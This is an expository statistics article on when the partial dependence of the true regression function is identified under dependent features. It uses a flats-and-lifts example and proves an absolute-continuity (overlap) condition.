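# Identifying the partial dependence of the true regression function when features are dependent

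## Partial dependence of a model and of the true regression function

Partial dependence summarises how a function changes with one or a few of its many inputs. To compute it for one input, we hold that input at a fixed value, let the others vary as they do in the population, and average the function's output. Repeating this over a range of values gives a curve, the partial dependence plot. Data analysts mostly draw these plots to understand machine-learning models whose formulas are too complicated to read. Many also want to use the curve to learn about the true relationship between the inputs and the quantity that the model predicts. When the inputs are related to one another, however, the curve may depend on combinations of inputs that never occur, a problem that collecting more data will not solve.

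### Features, distributions and the regression function

Features are the inputs used for prediction, and the outcome, $Y$, is the quantity to predict. $X_S$ denotes the feature of interest and $X_C$ the remaining features. In a small invented example, each flat in a city either has a lift ($X_S = 1$) or does not ($X_S = 0$), and is in either a tall building ($X_C = 1$) or a low one ($X_C = 0$). The outcome is the monthly rent in euros.

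The joint distribution of the features gives the probability of each combination. The marginal distribution of one feature ignores the other, and comes from adding up a row or a column:

| | Low building | Tall building | Marginal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lift | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lift | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The zero is there because this city's building rules forbid tall buildings without lifts.

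The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set with probability one. Here it consists of three of the four combinations. With continuous features, the support can contain values that never occur in practice. For example, two standard normal variables with correlation 0.9 have the whole plane as their support, although the density at the point $(3, -3)$ is only $e^{-90}$ times the density at the centre. If the correlation is exactly 1, the support is a line.

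Two features are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Their joint distribution is then the product of the two marginals, which mathematicians call a product measure (a "measure" here is a rule that assigns probabilities to sets). If the features were independent in the city, each no-lift cell would have probability $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ and each lift cell $0.3$. The marginals would not change, but a fifth of all flats would be in tall buildings without lifts.

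The regression function is the mean outcome given all the features, $m^*(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$. Suppose flats without a lift in low buildings rent for 900 euros on average, flats with a lift in low buildings for 1,000, and flats with a lift in tall buildings for 1,200. If the first feature is 1 for a flat with a lift and the second is 1 for a tall building, then $m^*(0,0) = 900$, $m^*(1,0) = 1000$ and $m^*(1,1) = 1200$. There are no rents to average for $(0,1)$ because no flats in tall buildings lack a lift.

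A fitted model $\hat m$, by contrast, is a prediction function that a learning algorithm has produced from a finite sample. It returns a number for every input, including inputs that never occur. The linear model $\hat m(x_S, x_C) = 900 + 100\,x_S + 200\,x_C$ reproduces all three mean rents exactly and returns 1,100 for the impossible flat.

### The definition

For any function $m$ of the features, the partial dependence (PD) on $X_S$ is

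$$v_S(x_S) = \int m(x_S, x_C)\, dP(x_C),$$

where $P(x_C)$ is the marginal distribution of the remaining features. The definition comes from Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, the paper that set out gradient boosting, a method that builds a predictor by adding up many small decision trees. With a sample of $n$ observations, an average replaces the integral:

$$\hat v_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m\big(x_S, x_C^{(i)}\big).$$

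To compute the PD in practice, one sets the lift column to 0 in every row of the table of flats, leaves the height column unchanged, runs the function on each altered row and averages the results, then repeats this with 1. For the linear model and the city's true proportions, the two values are $0.5 \cdot 900 + 0.5 \cdot 1100 = 1000$ and $0.5 \cdot 1000 + 0.5 \cdot 1200 = 1100$. Their difference, 100, is the model's coefficient on the lift. More generally, if a function is additive, $m(x) = g(x_S) + h(x_C)$, its PD is $g$ plus a constant, and Friedman observed that the curve then describes the role of $X_S$ completely.

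It can be much less informative when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, drew 1,000 observations from

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \varepsilon,$$

with independent features uniform on $(-1, 1)$ and normal noise $\varepsilon$. The slope in $X_2$ is $+5$ for half of the cases and $-5$ for the other half. A boosted tree model fitted to these data gave a PD curve for $X_2$ that was close to flat, even though a simple scatterplot showed that $X_2$ matters a great deal. The model was not at fault here: the PD of the regression function itself is exactly zero for every value of $X_2$, because the two slopes cancel in the average.

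The integral deliberately uses the marginal distribution. Friedman also considered averaging over the conditional distribution of $X_C$ given $x_S$, and pointed out that this mixes the effect of $X_S$ with the effects of the features that accompany it. In the city, flats without lifts are all in low buildings, so the linear model's conditional average for them is 900. Five sixths of the flats with lifts are in tall buildings, so their conditional average is about 1,167. The difference is 267 euros rather than 100, because it also includes an effect of building height. The marginal average avoids this mixing but requires the function's value at $(0,1)$, where there are no flats.

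### Two targets

So far $m$ could be any function. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, a paper mainly about computing PD curves quickly for tree-based models, separate two things that people want from them. Somebody who wants to understand a trained credit-scoring model, and nothing beyond it, is after the model PD:

$$v_S^{\hat m}(x_S) = E\big[\hat m(x_S, X_C)\big].$$

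Somebody who wants to know how the features relate to the outcome is after the ground-truth PD:

$$v_S^{m^*}(x_S) = E\big[m^*(x_S, X_C)\big].$$

(Their $m^*$ is usually the conditional mean, but it may also be a conditional quantile, such as the median rent given the features.) The analyst computes the same sample average of $\hat m$ whether the target is the model's PD or the ground-truth PD. Goldstein and colleagues note that estimating the ground-truth PD this way involves two approximations, because it uses the fitted model in place of the true function and a sample average in place of the integral.

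A decision tree can fit the city's rents as well as the linear model does and still have a different PD. Suppose the tree splits first on height, uses the lift only in low buildings, and predicts 1,200 for every flat in a tall building. It matches the three mean rents just as well as the linear model, and the two models agree on every flat in the city. But the tree's PD rises from $0.5 \cdot 900 + 0.5 \cdot 1200 = 1050$ without a lift to 1,100 with one, an increase of 50 instead of the linear model's 100. Each curve correctly describes its own model, but we can't tell from the models' fit to the existing flats which curve, if either, is the PD of the true regression function.

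Friedman was already aware of this gap. He wrote that interpretive tools such as PD plots can inform us about the underlying relationship to the extent that the fitted function at least qualitatively reflects the true one. The true function's curve became a formal object of study two decades later, when Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) compared PD plots with classical statistics in the preprint *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*. A coefficient in a linear regression has a counterpart in the process that generated the data, so one can ask how far the estimate is likely to be from it. Random forests and neural networks have no such parameters, and PD plots had come into use for them without a stated estimand, the quantity being estimated. Molnar and colleagues proposed applying the PD formula to the true function. They call the result the DGP-PD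 (for "data generating process"), which is the same as the ground-truth PD.

With this definition one can measure, at least in simulations, how far a model's curve is from the true one, and work out what contributes to the error. The preprint described the question of whether the estimands are desirable for particular kinds of data as "out-of-scope for this work", and added that extrapolation under dependent features might be among the biggest issues for PD.

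Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) published the work under the same title but treated this point somewhat differently. Their motivating example is an imagined researcher who fits a random forest to 918 heart-disease records, sees the predicted risk rise with age, and wonders whether the shape of the curve reflects the process behind the data or only her model. She uses the conditional average to avoid extrapolation. They extend the definition to cover both marginal and conditional averaging, and replace the sentence about scope with a warning that the marginal version may not even be well defined when features are strongly correlated. Their example of an impossible input is a person who is 2 metres tall and weighs 4 kilograms. They say practitioners must decide whether the estimand is relevant to their question.

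The estimand is still in use. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, define PD once for an arbitrary function and then insert either the fitted model or the true function. One of their simulations uses $m^*(x) = x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal with correlation 0.9. The ground-truth PD, which can be computed by hand, is $x_1 + \tfrac12$ for the first feature and $x_2^2/2$ for the second. The correlation does not affect either result because the integral uses only marginal distributions. Their assumptions for PD require, among other things, that the averaged values have a finite mean and variance, but they do not restrict which feature combinations can occur. This causes no difficulty in a simulation, where $m^*$ is known and can be evaluated anywhere, but an analyst with real data has only the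 data from which to estimate $m^*$.

### Identification and the claim

Statisticians and economists strictly distinguish estimation error from identification when considering what can be learned from data about the ground-truth curve. Suppose the analyst has a sample of 50 flats, about 20 of them in low buildings without lifts. The average rent of those 20 will differ from the true 900 by some amount, which will tend to shrink as the sample grows. This difference is estimation error. Identification concerns what would remain unknown if the sample were infinite. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the term's many meanings in econometrics, roughly defines a quantity as identified if knowing the whole population would be enough to know that quantity. If it would not be enough, no consistent estimator exists, i.e. no procedure can be relied on to approach the right answer as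 data accumulate.

Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give a definition general enough for the present purpose. Take the set $\mathcal S$ of all states of the world that one is prepared to consider. Let $\lambda(S)$ be what one could observe in state $S$, and $\theta(S)$ what one would like to learn. Then $\theta$ is identified at an observation $\ell_0$ if there is a single value $\vartheta_0$ such that

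$$\theta(S) = \vartheta_0 \quad \text{for every } S \in \mathcal S \text{ with } \lambda(S) = \ell_0.$$

The city illustrates one of their examples, the problem of fixed margins. Suppose the housing office publishes only that 40% of flats have no lift and that 50% are in tall buildings. The table above fits these figures, but so does the product measure, under which a fifth of all flats are in tall buildings and have no lift. The marginals therefore do not identify the joint distribution, even if the office counted every flat. If we assume that the features are independent, $\mathcal S$ contains only product measures, and the two published figures determine the whole table. Identification is always relative to assumptions, and even a false assumption can make a quantity identified.

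With unlimited data, one could observe the joint distribution of the features and the outcome. The ground-truth PD is identified if all regression functions compatible with that distribution, and with any further assumptions, have the same PD.

Liu and colleagues make a definite claim about when this happens. They call the ground-truth curve "only identified in settings in which $P^X$ is a product measure", where $P^X$ is the joint distribution of the features, unless one imposes regularity conditions that keep extrapolation from leaving the curve undetermined. Their example of such a condition is a parametric model, which fixes the form of the regression function up to finitely many unknown numbers (a straight line with unknown intercept and slope, say). Extrapolation has a precise sense here. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define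 it as inference about a conditional function, such as a conditional mean, outside the support of the variables it conditions on. They describe it as straightforward in parametric models and challenging in nonparametric ones, which leave the form of the function open. (Pfister is also one of the authors of the claim.)

Liu and colleagues also hold that the model PD needs no such assumptions. They reason that how $\hat m$ behaves outside the support of its training data can itself be worth knowing.

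## When the data determine the ground-truth curve

In the city of flats, complete data would determine only one of the two ground-truth values. For flats with a lift, the value is 1,100 euros, the average of two rents for flats that exist. For flats without a lift, it is $0.5 \cdot 900 + 0.5\, m^*(0,1)$, and data on existing flats give no information about $m^*(0,1)$, the rent on which the linear model and the decision tree disagreed.

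Liu and colleagues claim that, without regularity conditions, the ground-truth curve is identified only if the features' joint distribution is a product measure. The settled value casts doubt on this claim, because it is half of the curve and is identified even though lifts and building height are strongly dependent in this city. The exact condition for identifying the whole curve is also much weaker than independence.

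### The condition and its proof

The joint distribution $P^X$ determines which combinations of features appear in the data. The PD weights these combinations differently. The paper *Function Trees* (2024) describes it as an average over a distribution in which the two groups of features are independent. $P_S$ and $P_C$ denote the marginal distributions of $X_S$ and $X_C$, and $P_S \otimes P_C$ denotes their product.

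The data can fail to determine the curve when some set of combinations, like the city's tall buildings without lifts, has positive probability under the product but zero probability under the joint distribution. There is no such set if every set $N$ with $P^X(N) = 0$ also has $(P_S \otimes P_C)(N) = 0$. The product is then absolutely continuous with respect to the joint distribution, written $P_S \otimes P_C \ll P^X$. This is the precise form of overlap, the condition that every combination used in the average can occur in the data.

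> *Theorem.* Suppose $m^*$ may be any function for which the averages exist. Then $v_S(x_S)$ is identified for almost every $x_S$ if and only if $P_S \otimes P_C \ll P^X$.

"Almost every" allows exceptions on a set of $x_S$ values that has probability zero under $P_S$.

For sufficiency, let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be two regression functions that fit the same joint distribution of features and outcome. They can differ only on a set $N$ with $P^X(N) = 0$, because the distribution fixes the conditional mean everywhere else. By absolute continuity, $N$ has probability zero under the product too. Now cut $N$ into slices, where $N_{x_S}$ contains the values $x_C$ for which $(x_S, x_C)$ lies in $N$. Then

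$$0 = (P_S \otimes P_C)(N) = \int P_C(N_{x_S})\, dP_S(x_S).$$

An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if almost all of them are zero. So for almost every $x_S$, the two functions agree at almost every $x_C$, and their integrals over $x_C$ are equal.

For necessity, suppose the condition fails, so that some set $N$ has $P^X(N) = 0$ but positive probability under the product. Take any regression function $m$ that fits the data and add a constant $c$ to it on $N$ only. The new function fits exactly as well, since no data fall in $N$. Its PD at $x_S$ is higher by $c\,P_C(N_{x_S})$, and by the formula above this factor is positive for a set of $x_S$ values with positive probability. Hence the curve moves. Since $c$ can be any number, the curve can take any value at all at those $x_S$. (With an outcome that has a known range, such as a probability, $c$ is limited, but the data still don't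 single out one curve.)

There is also a constructive way to see sufficiency. Under absolute continuity there is a weight function $w$ that turns averages over the joint distribution into averages over the product. If the features have a joint density $f$ with marginal densities $f_S$ and $f_C$, the weight is

$$w(x_S, x_C) = \frac{f_S(x_S)\, f_C(x_C)}{f(x_S, x_C)}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_S(x_S) = E\big[\,w(X)\,Y \mid X_S = x_S\,\big].$$

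The formula on the right contains only outcomes that occur. With probabilities in place of densities, it also works for the identified half of the city's curve. One sixth of the flats with lifts are in low buildings, where the weight is $0.3/0.1 = 3$, and five sixths are in tall ones, where it is $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. The weighted mean rent is $\tfrac16 \cdot 3 \cdot 1000 + \tfrac56 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 1200 = 1100$, the correct value, whereas the unweighted mean is about 1,167. For flats without lifts, the formula would require an infinite weight on an empty cell.

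Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, arrive at the same ratio while seeking a measure of a feature's importance that does not shrink merely because the feature is correlated with others. They replace the features' joint density with the product of the marginals and leave the distribution of the outcome given the features unchanged. Among all distributions with independent feature groups, the result is the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Under this new distribution, the mean outcome given one group of features equals the ground-truth PD for that group. Their estimator weights the residuals by the ratio of the product density to the joint density.

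The nearest published precedent for the theorem comes from causal inference. Gill and Robins (2001), in *Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Data*, study patients who receive a series of treatments, each of which may depend on earlier test results. When there is one test followed by one treatment, their central formula averages the outcome, given the test result and treatment, over the marginal distribution of test results. This is the PD integral with the treatment as the feature of interest.

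They consider plans that draw the treatment at random from a chosen distribution. They assume that, given the test results, this distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to that of the treatments patients actually received. They prove that the formula then has the same value for every version of the conditional distributions. If the plan ignores the test results and draws treatments from their marginal distribution, the assumption becomes $P_S \otimes P_C \ll P^X$. Ying (2022), in *Causality for Complex Continuous-time Functional Longitudinal Studies*, writes the assumption in the same form for patients whose treatments change at irregular times, and calls it positivity, its usual name in causal inference.

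### What continuity adds

The words "almost every" in the theorem are unavoidable as long as $m^*$ is unrestricted. A continuous feature takes any particular value, such as $x_S = 3$, with probability zero, so one can redefine $m^*$ along that whole line without affecting the data. Gill and Robins give an example in which a treatment is uniform on $[0,1]$, and the outcome is 0 whenever the treatment is below $\tfrac12$ and 1 whenever it is above. The data do not determine the outcome at exactly $\tfrac12$, and they conclude that one should not ask for it. At any other treatment value the outcome is continuous, and they take the continuous choice as compelling. They also show that if the conditional distributions can vary continuously over the support, there is only one way for them to do so.

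Continuity of $m^*$ is a restriction, though a mild one, and it changes the condition. The ground-truth PD of a continuous $m^*$ is identified at every $x_S$ in the support of $X_S$ if and only if

$$\operatorname{supp}(P_S) \times \operatorname{supp}(P_C) \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(P^X).$$

In words, every value that $X_S$ can take must be able to occur, at least approximately, with every value that $X_C$ can take. (The opposite inclusion always holds, so the joint support must be exactly the product of the two marginal supports. For two continuous features that range over intervals, this makes it a filled rectangle.)

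To prove sufficiency, suppose two continuous functions fit the data but differ at some point of the joint support. By continuity, they also differ on a small ball around that point. By the definition of the support, every such ball has positive probability, so the two functions can't both fit. They therefore agree on the whole joint support, which includes every point the PD uses.

For necessity, suppose the support lacks some pairing $(s, c)$ of values from the marginal supports. Supports are closed, so a small rectangle around $(s,c)$ also contains no data. Adding to $m^*$ a smooth bump that is positive inside this rectangle and zero outside gives another continuous function that fits the data equally well. But $X_C$ has positive probability of falling near $c$, so the new function's PD is higher than that of $m^*$ for all $x_S$ near $s$.

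Gill and Robins's version of the condition, for a fixed treatment level, requires that every test result in the support, when paired with that treatment, be in the joint support. A similar condition appears in work on marginal integration, a technique from the 1990s that estimates a regression function of several features and then integrates it over all but one of them. Boente and Martínez (2015), in *Marginal integration M-estimators for additive models*, develop a variant that resists outliers. They integrate over a product measure that the analyst chooses, and they assume that its support is bounded and lies inside the support of the features' density. They don't assume that the features are independent.

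Absolute continuity implies a product-shaped support, because the region outside the joint support has joint probability zero and so must have product probability zero. The converse is false. Let $X_S$ be uniform on $[0,1)$, and let $q_1, q_2, \dots$ list the rational numbers in that interval. Let $X_C = (X_S + Q) \bmod 1$, where $Q$ is independent of $X_S$ and equals $q_k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. All data lie on diagonal lines that wrap around the unit square, one for each $q_k$. Together the lines have zero area, but they pass arbitrarily close to every point in the square, so the support is the full square. Both marginals are uniform, so the product measure is ordinary area. The region off the lines therefore has product probability one but joint probability zero, and absolute continuity fails.

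If we assume that $m^*$ is continuous, its values on the stripes determine its values in the gaps between them. Without that assumption, we could add a constant to $m^*$ in the gaps and shift the entire curve by that constant. The distribution is contrived, and for features with an ordinary joint density the two conditions usually hold or fail together. But the example shows that having the whole square as the support is enough only with an assumption about $m^*$.

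### A binary example

The theorem is easiest to check when each feature has two values. Let the four combinations have these probabilities and mean outcomes, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1:

| | $X_2 = 0$ | $X_2 = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $X_1 = 0$ | probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2$, mean 0 | probability $\varepsilon/2$, mean $a$ |
| $X_1 = 1$ | probability $\varepsilon/2$, mean $b$ | probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2$, mean 1 |

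Each feature is 0 or 1 with probability $\tfrac12$, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. The correlation between them is $1 - 2\varepsilon$. The ground-truth PD for the first feature is therefore $v_1(0) = (0 + a)/2$ and $v_1(1) = (b + 1)/2$, and the contrast between them is

$$v_1(1) - v_1(0) = \frac{1 + b - a}{2}.$$

This expression does not contain $\varepsilon$, which matters only for whether we can learn $a$ and $b$.

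At $\varepsilon = 0$ the features are always equal, so we can't learn $a$ or $b$ from the data. If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the outcome equals the first feature and the contrast is 1. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the outcome equals the second feature and the contrast is 0. If $a = 5$ and $b = 0$, the contrast is $-2$. All three cases produce identical data. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the features always differ, and we can't learn the mean outcomes for $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ instead.

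For every $\varepsilon$ strictly between 0 and 1, all four combinations occur and the contrast is identified, even though the features are independent only at $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$. When $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the correlation is 0.998 and only one individual in a thousand has unequal features, but with unlimited data there are unlimited numbers of such individuals, and their mean outcomes give $a$ and $b$ exactly. The contrast remains identified however close $\varepsilon$ is to zero, but not at zero itself. With a finite sample, the estimates of $a$ and $b$ become noisier well before $\varepsilon$ reaches zero.

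Econometricians have an equivalent result for treatments with finitely many values. Their average structural function is the mean outcome at a given treatment, averaged over the marginal distribution of some control variables, so it is the same integral as partial dependence. *Heterogeneous Coefficients, Control Variables, and Identification of Multiple Treatment Effects* (2020) proves that, under an assumption that makes the controls adequate, this function is identified if and only if every treatment can occur at almost every value of the controls, a condition called common support.

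The proof works through a matrix of second moments of the treatment indicators given the controls, which must be invertible. In the binary example, with $X_1$ as the treatment and $X_2 = 0$, the matrix and its determinant are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \varepsilon \\ \varepsilon & \varepsilon \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \varepsilon - \varepsilon^2 = \varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon).$$

The determinant is the same for $X_2 = 1$. It is zero at $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ and nowhere else.

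### The two-block distribution

With continuous features, the condition can fail over large regions. One example, which we can call the two-block distribution, puts half of the probability uniformly on the square $[0,\tfrac12]^2$ and the other half uniformly on $[\tfrac12,1]^2$. The joint density is 2 on the two blocks and 0 elsewhere. Each feature on its own is uniform on $[0,1]$, so the empty regions can't be detected from the marginals. The product of the marginals is uniform on the whole unit square, but there are no data in the half of the square where one feature is below $\tfrac12$ and the other is above.

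For $x_S$ below $\tfrac12$ the PD splits into a part that the data determine and a part that they do not:

$$v_S(x_S) = \underbrace{\int_0^{1/2} m^*(x_S, x_C)\,dx_C}_{\text{identified}} + \underbrace{\int_{1/2}^1 m^*(x_S, x_C)\,dx_C}_{\text{not identified}}.$$

For $x_S$ above $\tfrac12$, the empty block is the one with $x_C < \tfrac12$, so the PD is not identified at any value of $x_S$. Adding a constant $c$ to $m^*$ on the empty block with $x_S < \tfrac12$ and $x_C > \tfrac12$ shifts the left half of the curve by $c/2$ and leaves the right half unchanged, so the data don't even determine which half is higher.

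Requiring $m^*$ to be continuous does not identify the curve here. Instead of a constant, we can add $c\,(\tfrac12 - x_S)(x_C - \tfrac12)$ on that empty block. This term is zero along both edges where the block meets the data, so $m^*$ stays continuous. The PD still changes by $c\,(\tfrac12 - x_S)/8$ for every $x_S$ below $\tfrac12$, and $c$ is arbitrary.

The correlation matrix cannot show whether a PD plot can be about the true regression function. The correlation in the two-block distribution is 0.75, well below the 0.998 of the binary example in which the contrast was identified. Even zero correlation does not guarantee identification. If a pair of features is uniform on a disc, the features are uncorrelated and each ranges over a full interval, but the corners of the surrounding square never occur. The product of the marginals puts about 9.5% of its probability into those corners.

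Gaps of this kind can also arise in real data. Zhang, Chen and Giessing (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition*, point to studies of air pollution, where everyone at a given location may experience the same pollution level, so most combinations of location and pollution level are missing. They illustrate this with a simulated exposure $T = \sin(\pi S) + E$, where the covariate $S$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$ and $E$ is uniform on $[-0.3, 0.3]$. For any given $S$, the exposure can vary over an interval of length 0.6 out of a total range of 2.6, so the joint support is a winding band that covers 23% of the rectangle $[-1,1] \times [-1.3,1.3]$.

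Failures are also common in econometrics. *Control Variables, Discrete Instruments, and Identification of Structural Functions* (2018) notes that the full support condition is often not satisfied in practice. This condition requires a control variable to have the same range at every treatment value as it has overall, which is weaker than independence but can still be demanding. The paper's example is the Engel curve, the relation between a household's income and its spending on a good, for which it cites Imbens and Newey (2009), *Identification and Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models Without Additivity*.

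### Is a product measure necessary?

If $P^X$ is a product measure, it equals $P_S \otimes P_C$, and the condition holds trivially. Liu and colleagues are therefore right that independence is sufficient for identification, but wrong that it is necessary, at least in the ordinary sense of "identified". The binary example is a counterexample for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 except $\tfrac12$, without any restriction on $m^*$.

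The distribution in Liu and colleagues' own simulations also satisfies the condition. They draw two normal features with variance 1 and correlation 0.3, and use correlations of 0, 0.1 and 0.7 in an appendix. A bivariate normal density with any correlation strictly between $-1$ and 1 is positive on the entire plane, and so is the product of its marginals. Both distributions therefore give probability zero to exactly the sets with no area. In one experiment the function is $m^*(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, whose PD for the first feature is $x_1$ because $X_2$ has mean zero. They derive this ground truth from the formula, but someone with unlimited data from the simulation could recover the same line without knowing the formula.

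Much stronger dependence than this is harmless. Suppose that in a small share $\delta$ of the population the two features are paired at random, and that in everyone else they are exactly equal, with the same marginal distribution for both features in both groups. Then

$$P^X = \delta\,(P_S \otimes P_C) + (1-\delta)\,R,$$

where $R$ is concentrated on the diagonal. A set with zero probability under $P^X$ must have zero probability under the product, for any positive $\delta$. The randomly paired minority is enough.

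With more than two features, the condition also depends on which feature we plot. Let $X_1$ be independent of $(X_2, X_3)$, and let $X_2$ and $X_3$ be continuous features that are always equal. The joint distribution of the three features is not a product measure, but the ground-truth PD for $X_1$ is still identified because $X_1$ is independent of the other two. The PD for $X_2$ is not identified, because it requires the regression function at points where $X_2 \neq X_3$, which never occur. Describing a whole data set as suitable or unsuitable for ground-truth PD would therefore be misleading.

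A theorem in the same paper also seems to conflict with the "only". Without assuming a product measure, Liu and colleagues prove that their estimator converges to the PD of a bounded target function if the fitted model converges to that function uniformly, meaning that the largest error over all feature values goes to zero. A quantity that isn't identified has no consistent estimator, so their uniform convergence assumption must already include whatever identification requires. No method could satisfy it in the empty half of the two-block square without further restrictions on $m^*$. Standard nonparametric methods do satisfy it on a bounded region where the density stays above some positive level and $m^*$ is smooth, whether or not the features are independent.

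The sentence is a passing remark in a paper about computation, and it can be read more charitably.

Perhaps "identified" stands for something like "possible to estimate reliably". Dependence certainly matters for that. The weight for two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$ is

$$w(x_1, x_2) = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\rho^2(x_1^2 + x_2^2) - 2\rho x_1x_2}{2(1-\rho^2)}\right).$$

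At the point $(2,-2)$ this is about 5 for a correlation of 0.3, and about $2 \times 10^{15}$ for a correlation of 0.9. In the second case the PD at $x_1 = 2$ is identified, but no realistic sample contains observations near $(2,-2)$. Verdinelli and Wasserman warn that when features are highly correlated, a large set of values will have no observed data, and the estimated average will be quite far from the true one. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish impossible combinations from those that a finite sample happens to miss, and only the impossible ones prevent identification.

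Even so, whether the joint distribution is a product measure is the wrong test of whether estimation will be reliable. In the binary example with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the features are dependent, but the largest weight is only 1.25. Conversely, two independent normal features violate the version of positivity that Zhang and colleagues state and say most existing estimators assume. It requires the conditional density of the treatment to be bounded away from zero, and a normal density approaches zero in the tails.

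More plausibly, "product measure" was meant to describe the shape of the support. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to extrapolation, and they say in their discussion that extrapolation "outside the support of $P_X$" can distort explanations of the ground truth. Pfister and Bühlmann also treat the support as the boundary. They class inference at points inside it as interpolation, which is feasible under conventional assumptions such as smoothness, and hold that a conditional mean is not identified outside it without further assumptions. If the joint support is the product of the marginal supports, the PD evaluates the regression function only at points inside the joint support. Replacing "$P^X$ is a product measure" with "$P^X$ has a product-shaped support" and assuming a continuous $m^*$ turns the claim into the support condition proved above.

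This reading has its own difficulty, because Liu and colleagues assume that the features have full support on their domain $\mathcal X$. If $\mathcal X$ is a product set, such as the whole plane, full support alone rules out extrapolation and identifies the ground-truth PD of every continuous $m^*$. If $\mathcal X$ is not a product set, as with the two blocks or the three kinds of flat in the city, the PD formula uses values of $m^*$ at points outside $\mathcal X$, where $m^*$ is undefined.

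## What the regression function means where no data occur

In the city of flats, the missing mean rent $m^*(0,1)$ is undefined as well as unknown. If a landlord keeps a flat's rent secret, that rent is unknown to us, but it is still a definite number. Tall buildings without lifts have no rents at all. When the features take finitely many values, the conditional mean is a ratio,

$$m^*(x) = \frac{E\big[Y\,\mathbb{1}\{X = x\}\big]}{P(X = x)},$$

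and at $(0,1)$ it is zero divided by zero.

### Versions of a conditional mean

With continuous features every single point has probability zero, so the ratio is no use anywhere. Mathematicians instead define the conditional mean through averages. A function $m$ qualifies if

$$E\big[m(X)\,g(X)\big] = E\big[Y\,g(X)\big] \quad \text{for every bounded function } g.$$

Many functions pass this test, and each is a "version" of the conditional mean. Any two versions agree with probability one, but they can differ in any way on a set of inputs with probability zero.

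The identification theorem assumed that $m^*$ has a value everywhere and concerned whether the data determine its average. If we drop that assumption and treat $m^*$ as just the collection of its versions, the same proof shows that all versions have the same PD, for almost every $x_S$, exactly when $P_S \otimes P_C \ll P^X$. When this condition fails, the ground-truth PD is not uniquely defined.

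Dawid and Constantinou (2014), in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, give a small example in which a valid version of a conditional mean is badly misleading. A patient's first measurement $L_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, $A$ is 1 for patients who receive a treatment and 0 for the others, and a later measurement is $L_2 = L_1 + A$. In the available data nobody receives the treatment. The function that equals $L_1$ when $A = 0$ and 0 when $A = 1$ is right for every patient in the data, so it is a valid version of the mean of $L_2$ given $L_1$ and $A$. Its average over $L_1$ at $A = 1$ is 0, but the mean of $L_2$ would be 1.5 if doctors treated everybody.

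So anyone who wants to talk about the true value at an input that never occurs has to add something to the joint distribution.

### A rule for every input

Pfister and Bühlmann add a Markov kernel $Q_0$, a rule that assigns to every input $x$ in a fixed domain $\mathcal X$ a probability distribution $Q_0(x, \cdot)$ for the outcome. Where there are data, the kernel must fit them:

$$P(X \in A,\; Y \in B) = \int_A Q_0(x, B)\, dP^X(x) \quad \text{for all sets } A \text{ and } B.$$

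(They print this condition only for $A = \mathcal X$, but then a kernel that ignored $x$ and always returned the overall distribution of $Y$ would pass too. Their argument needs the joint version.) The regression function is now

$$m^*(x) = \int y\, Q_0(x, dy),$$

which has a value at every $x$ in $\mathcal X$ and equals the ordinary conditional mean with probability one. In the city, one kernel might give tall buildings without lifts a mean rent of 1,100 euros and another 1,200. Both produce the same data. But if we posit that there is a true kernel, at most one of them can be it, and the missing rent is merely unknown.

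Pfister and Bühlmann describe a two-step process that first draws the features and then draws the outcome from $Q_0(x, \cdot)$, but they caution that these steps need not correspond to any real mechanism. Prediction in a changed population gives a more concrete sense in which one of the two kernels could be the true one. Statisticians often assume covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the features may change while the conditional mean stays the same. Suppose the city repeals its building rule and developers put up tall blocks without lifts. Under covariate shift, the true kernel is the one that gives the right rents for the new flats. Pfister and Bühlmann point out that predictions can be arbitrarily wrong wherever a new population falls outside the old support, unless one also restricts the function, as they do by deriving bounds from a smoothness assumption.

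A kernel contains no information about what would happen if somebody changed a feature. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give the example of a student whose grade depends on the hours she studied. A teacher can use grades to predict hours, perhaps even for a grade that no student has received yet, but giving a student extra points does not make her study longer.

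### Setting a feature to a value

A causal model also gives meaning to combinations that never occur. In the model that Pfister and Bühlmann use to discuss this, covariates $W$, a treatment $T$ and an outcome $Y$ arise in turn:

$$W \leftarrow \varepsilon_W, \qquad T \leftarrow h(W, \varepsilon_T), \qquad Y \leftarrow g(W, T) + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The arrows mean that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(T = t)$, replaces the second equation by $T \leftarrow t$ and leaves the other two unchanged. If $g$ is defined for every pair $(w, t)$, so is the mean outcome after the intervention, even for pairs that $h$ never produces. In the city example, $g$ would give the rent of a tall building after somebody removed its lift.

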